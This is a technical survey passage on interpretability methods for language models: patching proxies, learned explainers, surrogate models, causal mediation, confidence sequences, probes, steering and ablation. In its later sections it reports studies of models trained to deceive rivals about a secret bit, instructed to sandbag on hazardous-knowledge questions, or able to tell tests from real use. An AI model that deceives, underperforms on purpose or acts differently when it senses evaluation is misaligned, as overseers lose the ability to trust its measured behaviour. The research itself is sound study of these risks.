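- Every prompt must have the same chance of being in the sample. If the sample comes from a separate set of prompts, as in Guided-AP's calibration, both sets must come from the same distribution.
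- The proxy must not have learned from the sampled measurements. Gradient estimates satisfy this automatically, but a trained predictor needs separate training data or a method that allows for the overlap.

A better proxy makes the result more precise. If $S_e$ is the standard deviation of the errors, the standard error of the estimated average is

$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{n}{N}}\,\frac{S_e}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

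Suppose there are 10,000 prompts, and the standard deviation is 0.5 for a component's exact effects and 0.1 for the proxy's errors. Correcting the proxy's estimates with 100 exact patches gives a standard error of about 0.01. Without the proxy, the same precision would take about 2,000 patches. But if the estimates are unrelated to the exact effects, the errors vary more than the effects, and ignoring the proxy would be more precise. A later version of prediction-powered inference therefore multiplies the estimates by a weight, which shrinks towards zero when the proxy is uninformative.

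The formula uses the mean, but Guided-AP's single-prompt shift uses the median. In the invented layer, the median error is +0.08 and the mean is −0.04. Adding the median improves the estimates for most neurons, but using it to correct the layer's average effect would move that average in the wrong direction.

Applying the same correction to different groups can bias comparisons between them. Suppose a component's average effect is 1.0 in two versions of a model, but the proxy's average is 0.9 in the first and 0.7 in the second. If a researcher pools equal samples from both versions to estimate one correction, they add 0.2 to each average and get 1.1 and 0.9, a false difference of 0.2. Mozer shows that a larger sample doesn't remove this bias and recommends a separate correction for each group.

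### Targeting without bias

A researcher can focus on suspicious cases and still get an unbiased average, as long as every case has a known, nonzero chance of selection. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) divide each measured error by the case's chance of selection, so an error from a case with a 10% chance counts ten times. They make that chance proportional to the predicted size of the error, without predicting its direction.

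Patching only the components with the largest estimates breaks the requirement that every component have some chance of selection. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth show in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) that their weights cannot fully remove the bias when the selection method excludes some cases. They suggest choosing at random with a small probability and using the targeted method otherwise.

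*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies the same idea to interpretability experiments that concentrate on interventions where an explanation seems to fail. If half the draws come from the original distribution of interventions, no result gets a weight above 2.

The corrected estimate is noisy when some cases have little chance of selection. In the cancer example, 40 biopsies represent 400 patients with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity would be 77% if those biopsies had found two cancers and 87% if they had found one. A more elaborate sampling plan can also be less efficient than a simple one. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) update both the predictions and the selection rule after every new label. Their estimates remain unbiased, but on some datasets the extra adaptation made them less precise than those from simpler methods.

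### When calibration pays for itself

The single-prompt shift needs no earlier data, so it can be worthwhile on the first prompt, but the other uses require calibration. Zhang and colleagues projected how many prompts an analysis must cover before Guided-AP or the curvature version beats using the same compute for more patches. Their projection counts only the cases where learning helps.

| Use | Prompts needed to break even |
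|---|---|
| Correcting average effects | 527 to 2,744 |
| Choosing heads, 128 patches per prompt | 900 to 15,500 |
| Choosing heads, 16 patches per prompt | 1,900 to 24,000 |

These are extrapolations from 100 test prompts per task. For choosing heads, patching the largest estimates was significantly better than the alternative in 108 of 120 comparisons at a length of 1,000 prompts, and significantly worse in none.

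For a short analysis, it may be practical to patch every component exactly. On Qwen3-8B, 1,600 patches took 14 seconds, so patching all 1,152 heads would take about 10 seconds per prompt, or 17 minutes for 100 prompts. Full calibration, including overheads such as loading the model, took 6 to 18 minutes.

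## Models trained to predict audit results

Guided-AP learns only the errors in a gradient estimate. Li and colleagues drop the gradient estimate and train one language model, the *explainer*, to state in words what a patch would do to another, the *target*. The explainer is right much more often than an untrained model, but most of its accuracy doesn't depend on the activation being patched in. It also takes at least as much compute as the patch it predicts.

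### Patching experiments as training data

The prompts come from CounterFact, a dataset of simple factual statements. A typical prompt is "Rome is the capital of", followed by an instruction to answer with one of several listed options, such as France, Italy, Egypt or "unknown". The contrasting prompt lists the same options but names a different city. Each training example comes from a real activation-patching experiment. Li and colleagues chose one token and one of four blocks of neighbouring layers (nine layers per block in Qwen3-8B). They averaged that token's activations across the block in the contrasting run and patched the resulting vector into every layer of the block. This is coarser than patching a single head or neuron, and they did it so that enough of the patches would change the answer. They then recorded the most likely next token and whether the patch had changed it.

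The explainer receives the text of the original prompt, the token and layers to be patched, and the vector, which replaces a word's embedding in the question. It doesn't receive the contrasting prompt. It has to predict whether the patch would change the most likely output and what that output would be after the patch. Training adjusts only the explainer, not the target.

Most patches don't change the answer, but at a few combinations of token and layer, nearly all of them do. An explainer could score well by memorising those combinations, so Li and colleagues sampled roughly equal numbers of changed and unchanged outcomes. For one target model, Llama-3.1-8B, this left about 13,500 patches for training and 5,600 for testing.

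The test patches are new, but they come from the same dataset and target as the training patches and cover the same layer blocks and kinds of token. The results therefore show that an explainer can generalise to similar patches, but not whether it can handle new tasks, other types of component or a target it wasn't trained on.

### What the explainer learned

The table gives results for predicting patches in Qwen3-8B. An exact match means both parts of the reply are right. F1 combines precision and recall, and the F1 scores here are averaged over the "changed" and "unchanged" cases.

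| Explainer | Exact match (%) | Changed or unchanged (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained without the vector | 59.9 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 24.4 |

The untrained model is a weak baseline. On balanced data, answering "changed" every time would already give an F1 of about 33.

The explainer trained without the vector is a much better comparison. Its input doesn't directly show which city the patch brings in, yet its accuracy is only about four points lower, so most of the accuracy must come from the prompt and the location of the patch.

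The published counts for Llama-3.1-8B suggest the same conclusion. A lookup table that gives the most common training outcome for each kind of token in each layer block, with all the wrong answer options treated as one kind, would have an F1 of about 74 on the test patches. The trained explainer scored 77.5, and the version without the vector scored 73.9. Balancing the data overall did not remove the shortcut, because the outcomes were still very uneven within each combination of token and layer. However, the explainer did learn something beyond the shortcut, since the lookup table can't produce the new answer.

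Li and colleagues also tested whether a model explains itself better than another model can. Qwen3-8B scored ten points higher than Llama-3.1-8B at explaining Qwen3-8B, and Llama-3.1-8B scored seven points higher than Qwen3-8B at explaining Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers interpret this as *privileged access*, meaning that a model can draw on its own internals in a way another model can't.

The advantage is real, but it may have a simpler explanation. Even without the vector, Qwen3-8B predicted the effects of its own patches better than Llama-3.1-8B did with the vector. When a patch changes nothing, the correct reply includes the target's ordinary answer, which a copy of the target is already likely to give. The same applies to a second test, in which the explainer predicts how the target's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed. Qwen3-8B got 83.4% of its own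 cases exactly right and Llama-3.1-8B got 58.1%, but the correct reply always contains the answer the target gives without the hint.

A third task gives better evidence about internals. The explainer receives a direction in the target's activation space and describes the text that activates it, for example as "city names". Explainers whose own activations resembled the target's generally did best. The target, Llama-3.1-8B, explained its own directions better than a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did, and it reached 71% to 89% of its final scores with only 0.8% of the training set, or 1,024 directions per layer.

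A trained explainer can also save compute on descriptions, because the usual method runs the target on many texts and uses a second model to score candidate descriptions. An explainer the same size as the target doesn't save compute on patching. An exact patch takes one forward pass, while the explainer has to process the same prompt inside a longer question and then generate a reply. A much smaller explainer might save compute, but Li and colleagues didn't test one on patching.

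### Learned explainers before language models

Training a network to imitate a slow explanation method is an older idea, known as *amortised explanation*. Much of this work concerns *Shapley values*, which divide a prediction among the input features by how much each adds, averaged over combinations of the others. Computing them exactly for $d$ features takes $2^d$ runs of the model (*Selective Explanations*, 2024), which is over a million for 20 features. *FastSHAP* (2021) introduced a network that estimates all of them in one forward pass, without needing exact values as training labels. A similar network in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023) was 400 to 600 times as fast as a thorough sampling method. With limited training data, however, its correlation with the reference scores was only about 0.42 on one of the paper's two datasets.

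A learned explainer can also predict the label without giving the reason for it. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with L2X, which trains two networks together. A *selector* picks the most important parts of an input, and a *predictor* predicts the label from those parts alone. When the selector was limited to a single pixel of each handwritten digit image, the predictor still identified 96% of the digits. One pixel's value doesn't contain enough information to do that. The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the result in the pixel's position, as if a pixel in one corner meant "3" and a pixel in another meant "7". The paper proposes scoring the selections with a separate predictor trained on randomly chosen pixels, which can't have learned the code. *Hide&Seek* (2026) extends the analysis to outputs that are numbers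 instead of classes.

Li and colleagues' explainers can't develop a code like this, because their labels come from real experiments and there is no second network to decode it. But the explainers can still rely on signals that only correlate with the right answer. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, call this *causal bypass*. They fine-tuned language models to report one of the models' own activations, such as the value of a certain neuron at a certain word. On ordinary text, the reports correlated strongly with the true values. But when they replaced the neuron's activation with a random value and asked again, the reports were unrelated to the new value for neurons in late layers at any word except the last. In these cases, the models had apparently learned to infer the usual activation from the text without reading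 the neuron.

Including overwritten activations in the training data fixed much of the problem and made reports more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. However, the models still couldn't report on neurons or layers absent from training. Researchers could test the patching explainers in a similar way, by keeping the prompt, token and layers the same, swapping in a different vector, and checking whether the prediction changes when the exact result does.

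### Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

Outside researchers can't patch a closed model at all, so they often study an open model and hope that the findings carry over. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured how well this works for eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main test is BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages. For each question $x$, the score is the log-odds of the two answers,

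$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{true} \mid x) - \log P(\text{false} \mid x),$$

which anyone can compute if the provider reveals the probabilities of the top few tokens. They then compared pairs of models at four levels:

- *Prediction fidelity* is the R-squared between the two models' log-odds.
- *Attribution fidelity* is the R-squared between the changes in log-odds when the same sentence is deleted from the prompt.
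- *Mechanistic fidelity* compares internal responses, such as how much attention each model pays to a sentence. It requires access to both models.
- *Cross-level fidelity* tests whether the open model's internals predict the closed model's attributions.

Median prediction fidelity was 0.718 and median attribution fidelity was 0.451. Deleting single words instead of sentences lowered attribution fidelity to 0.168. Run-to-run noise explains almost none of the shortfall, since even the noisiest pair of models could have reached 0.913.

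The conference abstract of *Surrogate Fidelity* concludes that agreement on predictions substantially overstates agreement on behaviour. The full paper qualifies this, because much of the prediction fidelity comes from the two models simply choosing the same answer. Suppose that two models have log-odds of +5 on every true statement and −5 on every false one, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 2. Their R-squared is

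$$\left(\frac{25}{25 + 4}\right)^2 \approx 0.74,$$

even though within each group of statements their log-odds are unrelated. Attributions are differences between two log-odds, so this constant offset cancels.

When Chlenski and colleagues considered only questions whose correct answer was "true", prediction fidelity fell to 0.498 and attribution fidelity was 0.428. For "false" questions, they were 0.407 and 0.429. Among questions with the same answer that both models got right, attribution fidelity was much higher than prediction fidelity. High prediction fidelity across all questions pooled together is therefore weak evidence that two models reach their answers in the same way. It is still useful for choosing a stand-in, because the pairs with the highest prediction fidelity also tended to have the highest attribution fidelity (rank correlation 0.94).

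Similar internals were an even worse guide to attributions. Open models gave each sentence very similar amounts of attention (median R-squared of 0.904), but one model's attention explained only 0.2% of the variation in another's attributions. This is partly because attention can't be negative, while deleting a sentence can move the answer either way. Attention explained about 20% of the variation in the size of the effect, but almost none of the variation in its direction.

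### Errors on rare cases

A proxy's accuracy can vary widely between prompts, which an average doesn't show. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage most influenced GPT-4o's answer. They ranked the questions by how strongly Qwen's own answer depended on a single sentence. In the top third, Qwen identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the rest. Choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question was correct 63% of the time in the top third.

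Qwen was least useful for explaining closed models' mistakes when it didn't make the same mistakes itself. For each of six closed models, Chlenski and colleagues looked at the questions in the top third that the model answered wrongly. When Qwen made the same mistake, it found the most influential sentence 66% to 80% of the time. When Qwen answered correctly, it found that sentence only 40% to 49% of the time, no better than on questions outside the top third. Qwen's confidence in its answer didn't identify the questions on which it was a good guide to the closed models.

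The balanced test set for the patching explainers hides how often their predictions of a change would be wrong if few patches changed the output, which is the same problem that rare attacks create for a gate. Suppose an explainer correctly classifies 80% of the patches that change the output and 80% of those that don't, which is roughly Qwen3-8B's level. If only 2% of patches change the output, fewer than 8% of its predictions of a change will be correct.

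Average accuracy is also almost no evidence of how well the explainer handles important patches that are rare in the test, such as those that turn a refusal into compliance. If 5 of 5,600 patches were of this kind, getting all 5 wrong would lower accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, well within the standard error of about 0.7 points. To be 95% confident that the explainer is wrong on fewer than 5% of these patches, a researcher would need to test at least 59 of them, chosen at random, and find no errors. Li and colleagues' patching test includes no patches that turn a refusal into compliance, since every prompt asks for a fact.

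### After the target is retrained

An explainer learns from one version of the target, but developers keep training their models. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) studied a favourable case, in which the explainer and the target are the same network and change together. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answers would change if a hint or other cue were removed, using labels that described its behaviour before this training. A penalty limited changes to its ordinary answers, but they still drifted.

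The explanations mostly changed to match the behaviour as it drifted. Where the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new.

The labels also had to agree with the model's current behaviour often enough. When Guo and colleagues deliberately corrupted some labels, the method worked with 70% of them correct but failed with 60%. That threshold is probably not general. Labels from a Llama model agreed with the original Qwen labels on only 53% of examples, yet training on them still produced explanations that fitted Qwen's current behaviour best. Accuracy did fall, from 88% to 69%.

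A separate explainer, like those trained on patching results, doesn't change when its target is retrained. Guo and colleagues tested a close equivalent. They trained one copy of the model on invented questions full of nonsense words, alongside the usual explanation training. It predicted its own behaviour on those questions with 90.5% accuracy, though it had seen no explanations for them. Another copy, which had the explanation training but never saw the nonsense questions, predicted the first copy's behaviour only at chance level. An explainer's accuracy on one version of a target is therefore poor evidence of its accuracy on the next, and a developer who retrains the target needs to run new exact patches to check whether the explainer still works.

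## What exact patching can miss or misstate

A proxy that matched exact patching perfectly would reproduce patching's faults. Patching can miss components that matter, and it can produce effects through pathways the model doesn't normally use.

### When either component is enough

Suppose a model has two components, and either one is enough to produce the right answer. The score is 1 if at least one carries the signal from the original prompt and 0 if neither does. Patching either component alone leaves the score at 1 because the other still carries the signal, so each has a measured effect of zero. Patching both lowers the score to 0. A researcher who ranked components by their separate effects would discard both, and a gradient estimate that agreed exactly with patching would lead to the same mistake.

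Running the experiment in the other direction reveals them. The patches described so far use *noising*, which overwrites a component in the original run with its value from a contrasting prompt. *Denoising* starts from the contrasting run and restores one component's original value. In the example, restoring A alone raises the score from 0 to 1.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues relate the two using causal mediation analysis, which studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Let $Y(a)$ be the score on the original prompt, $Y(a')$ the score on the contrasting prompt, and $M$ the component. Noising measures the *natural indirect effect* and denoising measures the *pure indirect effect*:

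$$\text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')), \qquad \text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a').$$

The NIE is the patching effect $\Delta$ with its sign reversed. It equals the PIE plus an *interaction*, which measures how much the component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. For component A, the NIE is 0 and the PIE is 1, so the interaction is −1.

Denoising can miss components in the opposite case, where the answer requires both A and B. Restoring either one alone does nothing, although noising either one removes the behaviour. Testing groups of components would settle such cases, but 10,000 components form about 50 million pairs, before counting larger groups.

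A milder version of the either-or case occurs in GPT-2 small when the model must pick an end year later than a given start year. Replacing the output of one early MLP layer with its average over contrasting prompts lowers the score by 0.374, and doing the same to the next layer lowers it by 0.517. Replacing both lowers it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the two separate drops combined.

The interaction is zero if everything after the component is linear. Otherwise, it tends to be larger when the two prompts differ more. It is nearly zero in 99 of 129 small transformers that researchers compiled from hand-written programs to benchmark interpretability methods, so good results on those models are weak evidence about trained ones.

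### Interactions in the indirect-object circuit

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of indirect-object prompts. The score is the logit for the correct name minus the logit for the repeated one ("Anna" minus "Tom" in the earlier example). The contrasting prompts used new names and repeated none of them. The table lists six heads from the published circuit, with each head's rank in brackets. L9H6 means head 6 in layer 9.

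| Head | Role | Noising effect (NIE) | Denoising effect (PIE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Copies the right name | 0.294 (12) | 2.575 (1) |
| L9H6 | Copies the right name | −0.473 (142) | 1.085 (2) |
| L9H0 | Backup for copying | −0.024 (128) | 0.076 (12) |
| L8H6 | Steers attention away from the repeated name | 1.214 (1) | −0.021 (133) |
| L5H5 | Helps detect the repetition | 1.082 (2) | 0.020 (19) |
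| L4H11 | Helps detect the repetition | 0.451 (7) | 0.001 (62) |

Noising makes L9H6, one of the main name-copying heads, look harmful. Denoising makes the heads that detect a repeated name look useless, because restoring one of them has little effect when the heads it works with are still processing a prompt without one.

The backup heads only partly explain why noising understates the copying heads' effect. L10H2 behaves as a backup should, with its noising effect rising from 0.05 to 0.31 once the three main copying heads are patched. But three of the four backup heads that most resemble the main ones have almost the same effect whether or not the main heads are patched.

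More of the masking seems to come from L10H7, which normally pushes the model towards the wrong name. Patching it raises the score by 1.25 in the intact model but lowers it by 0.27 once the main copying heads are patched. This interaction is symmetric, so the copying heads' combined effect would be about 1.5 larger if L10H7 were already patched. That increase is more than twice the equivalent figure for any backup head.

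The ranking also depends on the contrasting prompt. If the researcher swaps the two names instead of introducing new ones, the contrasting prompt still contains a repeated name. Noising and denoising then rank the heads similarly, with a correlation of 0.919 instead of 0.509. But L5H5, which noising ranks second with new names, drops out of the top 26. The two sets of prompts test different parts of the task, so neither ranking is wrong.

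### The subspace illusion

A model can store information as a *direction*, a particular combination of many neurons' activations. Researchers can patch that direction without changing the rest of the activation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the model's output as expected even when the model doesn't use the direction.

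The simplest example is a network with three hidden neurons. For an input $x$, the neurons have values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third, which equals $x$. The first neuron isn't connected to the output and the second is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

Patching from a run on 5 into a run on 1, along the direction that weights the first two neurons equally, changes the sum of those neurons from 1 to 5 and leaves their difference at 1. The patched activations are therefore $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Patching the third neuron instead would give the same output, even though the patch along this direction leaves that neuron unchanged. The first neuron's value differs between the runs, and the patch uses that difference to activate the second neuron, which is normally inactive but affects the output.

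Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction in one MLP layer to change the model's answer on the indirect-object task when patched. Patching it reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching the whole layer *increased* the difference by 8%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks, with reductions of 140.7%, 127.5% and 123.6%. (Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.)

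In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these results as facts about how networks represent information. They argue that removing the ignored part of a direction is a bad test, because in the three-neuron network it eliminates 80% of the effect of patching the third neuron, which carries the input to the output. That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector shorter than length 1. Rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the vector produces the full change from 1 to 5. What remains of the illusory direction does too, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues had already called the distinction artificial there, because rotating the hidden layer's coordinates swaps the two directions.

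The two teams also disagree about the output measure. The MLP direction shifted the logit difference by almost half but changed only 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that a shift of this size matters, because several components often contribute to the same task and three such shifts would change the answer. The practical disagreement is small, since both teams found that the residual-stream direction changes at least 70% of answers. Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a separate experiment on factual recall, in which each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts.

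Later work suggests that the underlying problem is common. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that three popular kinds of intervention produce activations unlike the model's natural ones. Many of these departures are harmless because they don't affect later layers. Others activate neurons that are silent on every natural input, or have no visible effect in the tested context but change the answer in another. Adding a penalty for unnatural activations when training the direction reduced the departures without lowering accuracy. The penalty doesn't guarantee that the harmful departures disappear, and Grant and colleagues have no general way to identify them.

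*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares the effect of patching a learned direction with the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place. The MLP direction looks suspicious because its effect is much larger than the whole patch's (46.7% against −8%), but the residual-stream direction also exceeds the whole patch, so a larger effect is only a warning. Another precaution is not to search for the direction with the largest effect. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) instead chooses directions that vary as independently as possible, and patches them in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend.

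### Certified interventional fidelity

Researchers often report patching results as an average over a few thousand runs, with no measure of uncertainty. Asiaee's method, *certified interventional fidelity*, first defines what that average estimates. The researcher specifies a distribution of inputs $X$, a distribution of interventions $I$ and a score $Y$ between 0 and 1. The target is the expected score, $\theta = \mathbb{E}[Y(X, I)]$. To test a circuit, for example, the researcher can restore its original activations in the contrasting run. The score is then the share of the original behaviour that returns, clipped to between 0 and 1.

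An ordinary 95% confidence interval for such an average, which makes no assumption about the spread of the scores, has a half-width of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}},$$

or 0.030 after $n = 2{,}000$ runs. It is valid only if the researcher chose $n$ in advance. Someone who checks the result repeatedly and stops when it looks good will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

A *confidence sequence* avoids this by giving an interval after every run, with a 95% chance that *all* of them contain $\theta$. The simplest version divides the 5% error allowance among all possible sample sizes, which increases the half-width at 2,000 runs to 0.070.

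In a more efficient version, a separate imaginary gambler bets against each candidate value of $\theta$, using only past results. If the candidate is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. The researcher can therefore rule out any candidate whose gambler succeeds. In Asiaee's indirect-object experiments, where the scores varied little, the interval's half-width after 2,000 runs was about 0.005.

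This version needed 102 runs to certify that a 13-head circuit recovers at least 90% of the behaviour on average, compared with 1,875 for the simpler one. Certifying three name-copying heads alone took 110 runs. The other heads may still be necessary, because restoring activations is denoising, which gives almost no credit to the heads that detect the repeated name.

The guarantee also lets the researcher concentrate on suspected failures, using the weights described earlier, but doing so didn't save runs in a small comparison with five random seeds. Sampling guided by past failures took a median of 118 runs to show that a poor explanation was poor, compared with 88 for ordinary random sampling. Certifying a borderline good explanation took 3,800 runs with guided sampling and 1,217 with random sampling.

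The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The inputs are independent draws from the stated distribution.
- The score stays within fixed limits.
- Every intervention in the stated distribution keeps some chance of selection.
- The researcher sets each sampling rule before seeing the next result.

Testing many components also requires a correction for multiple comparisons. The simplest one divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of components, which leaves about 0.035% for each of 144 heads.

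Even with a valid certificate, an average score of 0.95 can include complete failure on one prompt in twenty. Clipping negative scores to 0 can hide more failures. If a patch fully restores the behaviour on half of the prompts and pushes it equally far the wrong way on the rest, the unclipped average is 0, but the clipped average is 0.5.

The choice of interventions can matter more than the uncertainty. In one of Asiaee's experiments, a simplified image classifier kept 256 of the original's 512 hidden units. The two networks agreed 99.0% of the time when each retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped with its value from another image, but only 68.9% of the time when that chance was 50%. Fidelity also depended on how it was measured. In another test with 50% swaps, it was 0.674 when measured by matching answers and 0.578 by differences in the output probabilities. Asiaee recommends reporting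 results for several intervention distributions and acknowledges that the method can't establish whether an explanation captures the right causal structure.

### Specifying what a proxy matches

Agreement between a proxy and patching is evidence only about patching results for the particular inputs, components, output measures and patch direction tested. For indirect-object prompts with new names, the noising and denoising rankings of the heads in GPT-2 medium had a correlation of only 0.15, so a proxy that ranked noising effects perfectly would have the same low correlation with denoising effects. Validation should also include patching some groups of components together, since single patches can't show whether the proxy has missed a redundant pair.

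*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limit of patching itself, using refusals as an example. If changing a layer's activations changes how often a model refuses, the experiment supports a claim about that intervention on the tested prompts. It doesn't show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the same intervention would work against a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around the model's refusals). A proxy that accurately predicts the experiment's result adds no evidence for either of these broader claims.

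## Whether a probe reads something the model uses

Researchers usually test a probe only against labels. High accuracy shows that the information is in the activations, but finding out whether the model uses it takes an intervention.

### Fitting a linear probe

To fit a linear probe, a researcher records activations $a_1, \dots, a_n$ from one layer on $n$ prompts, each with a label $y_i$ of 0 or 1. The simplest recipe is a difference of means, which subtracts the average activation for one label from the average for the other:

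$$w = \bar a_{y=1} - \bar a_{y=0}.$$

Logistic regression instead searches for the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big], \qquad p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot a_i + b)}},$$

usually with a penalty on large weights.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) used the first recipe to study *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Its probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction and 0.584 for a classifier based on prompt length.

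Neither recipe uses the model's behaviour, so a probe can rely on anything in the activations that correlates with the label. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained Gemma-2-9B to report a secret bit (0 or 1) truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally prompts, the true bit always matches the answer the model should give, so a probe fitted on those prompts could be tracking either one. On rival prompts, the probe's AUROC for the true bit was 0.006, meaning its scores ranked the two bit values almost perfectly in reverse.

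A probe fitted on both kinds of prompt recovered the true bit from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000, so the earlier result does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth. This is weak evidence about the model's beliefs, because the prompt states the bit outright. Ordinary validation can miss a probe's failure on a different kind of prompt. In a similar experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were both perfect on held-out ally prompts but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival prompts.

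### Decoding, steering and ablation

When researchers write that a model "represents" something, they may be making any of three claims, listed from weakest to strongest. In the formulas, $v$ is the probe's direction scaled to length 1.

1. *The information is present.* The test is the probe's accuracy on held-out examples.
2. *Pushing along the direction changes behaviour.* The test is *steering*, which replaces the activation $a$ with $a + \alpha v$ for some strength $\alpha$ while the model runs.
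3. *Removing the direction stops the behaviour.* The test is *ablation*, which replaces $a$ with $a - (a \cdot v)\,v$, so that nothing is left along $v$.

Both interventions need a control, because disturbing a network in any direction can change what it does. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), ablating a direction linked to derailed responses reduced them from 21 of 50 to 9, and from 23 to 5 when the training and test prompts were swapped. Ablating a random direction resulted in 19 and 23 derailed responses.

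Steering is the easier test to pass, because a large shift along a mostly irrelevant direction can still change behaviour. Suppose a model refuses a request when its "harm" activation exceeds 0.1. In the training data, harmful requests average 1 on formality and 0.2 on harm, while harmless ones average 0 on both. The difference of means, scaled to length 1, is about $(0.98, 0.20)$ in formality and harm, so the probe mostly measures formality. Adding this vector to an average harmless request still raises harm to about 0.20, which is enough to make the model refuse.

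Adding this direction to a harmless request at $(0, 0)$ raises harm to 0.20 and makes the model refuse, so steering works. But removing the direction from a harmful request at $(0, 0.2)$ lowers harm only to 0.19, and the model still refuses. Removing it from a casual harmless request at $(-1, 0)$ raises harm to 0.19 and causes a refusal.

Some probes fail even the steering test. Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama-3.3-70B to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the evaluation-awareness probes recovered less than 5% of the loss. Adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%, so the behaviour did depend on what the model was told about its situation. They also steered with features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks activations down into many features, few of them active at once. The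 best feature recovered 25%, but one for Japanese emoticons recovered 21.8%, so steering without controls could easily mislead. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites earlier work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which steering test awareness did change safety-relevant behaviour, but the size and direction of the change differed between models.

A direction that decodes the truth more accurately can have less effect when used for steering. Jayabahu steered a model instructed to deceive rivals and measured how often it answered rivals truthfully when the bit was 1. Steering along the accurate truth direction moved that rate between 37% and 52%. Steering along the direction fitted only on ally prompts, which decoded the truth less accurately, moved it between 16% and 93%.

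A direction can also affect behaviour without predicting it on individual prompts. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that probes could separate tests from real conversations in all six models they studied. Steering towards the test side made models mention being tested more often, raising a judge model's score by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. But the rank correlation between the probe's and judge's scores never exceeded 0.19.

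That low correlation is weaker evidence against the probe than it seems, because at least 93.9% of each model's outputs scored zero. Even a perfect probe could have reached only about 0.41, counting each output separately. The comparison with random directions is stronger evidence, since in four of the six models the probe's highest correlation was below the highest for random directions.

### The necessity check

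A forum report from 2026 applied all three tests to refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in four model families. Steering worked throughout. Ablation changed the behaviour as expected in 17 of 22 settings. In the other 5, no tested direction had the expected effect when ablated.

The report attributes failures to the kind of mixture in the formality example. In Gemma-2, ablating the difference-of-means direction for refusal raised refusals by 3 percentage points. The author then removed the largest source of variation within each class and refitted the direction. Ablating the new direction lowered refusals by 17 points. This is useful evidence that the fitting method matters, but the success rate of 17 out of 22 should not be expected elsewhere, because the author set the rule for choosing between the two directions on the same 22 settings, which cover only two behaviours.

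Ablation is also a weaker test than it seems, as Jiang (2026) explains in *Refit the Probe*. Suppose a model stores a binary label $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe uses the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$. The model's behaviour collapses if it also uses the first copy and stays the same if it uses the second. Either way, a new probe can still read $y$ from the second copy, so the ablation has tested whether the model depends on the first copy, not whether it needs the information.

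Jiang found that small sequence models encoded the same information in more than one direction. The models had known internal states, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. When Jiang ablated the direction a probe read, newly fitted probes generally recovered the original accuracy. Jiang then removed one direction after another, refitting each time, until no linear probe beat chance or the number of removed directions reached a limit. On two tasks, removing a single direction reduced the models' performance by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and model, while removing random sets of the same size reduced it by less than 4%.

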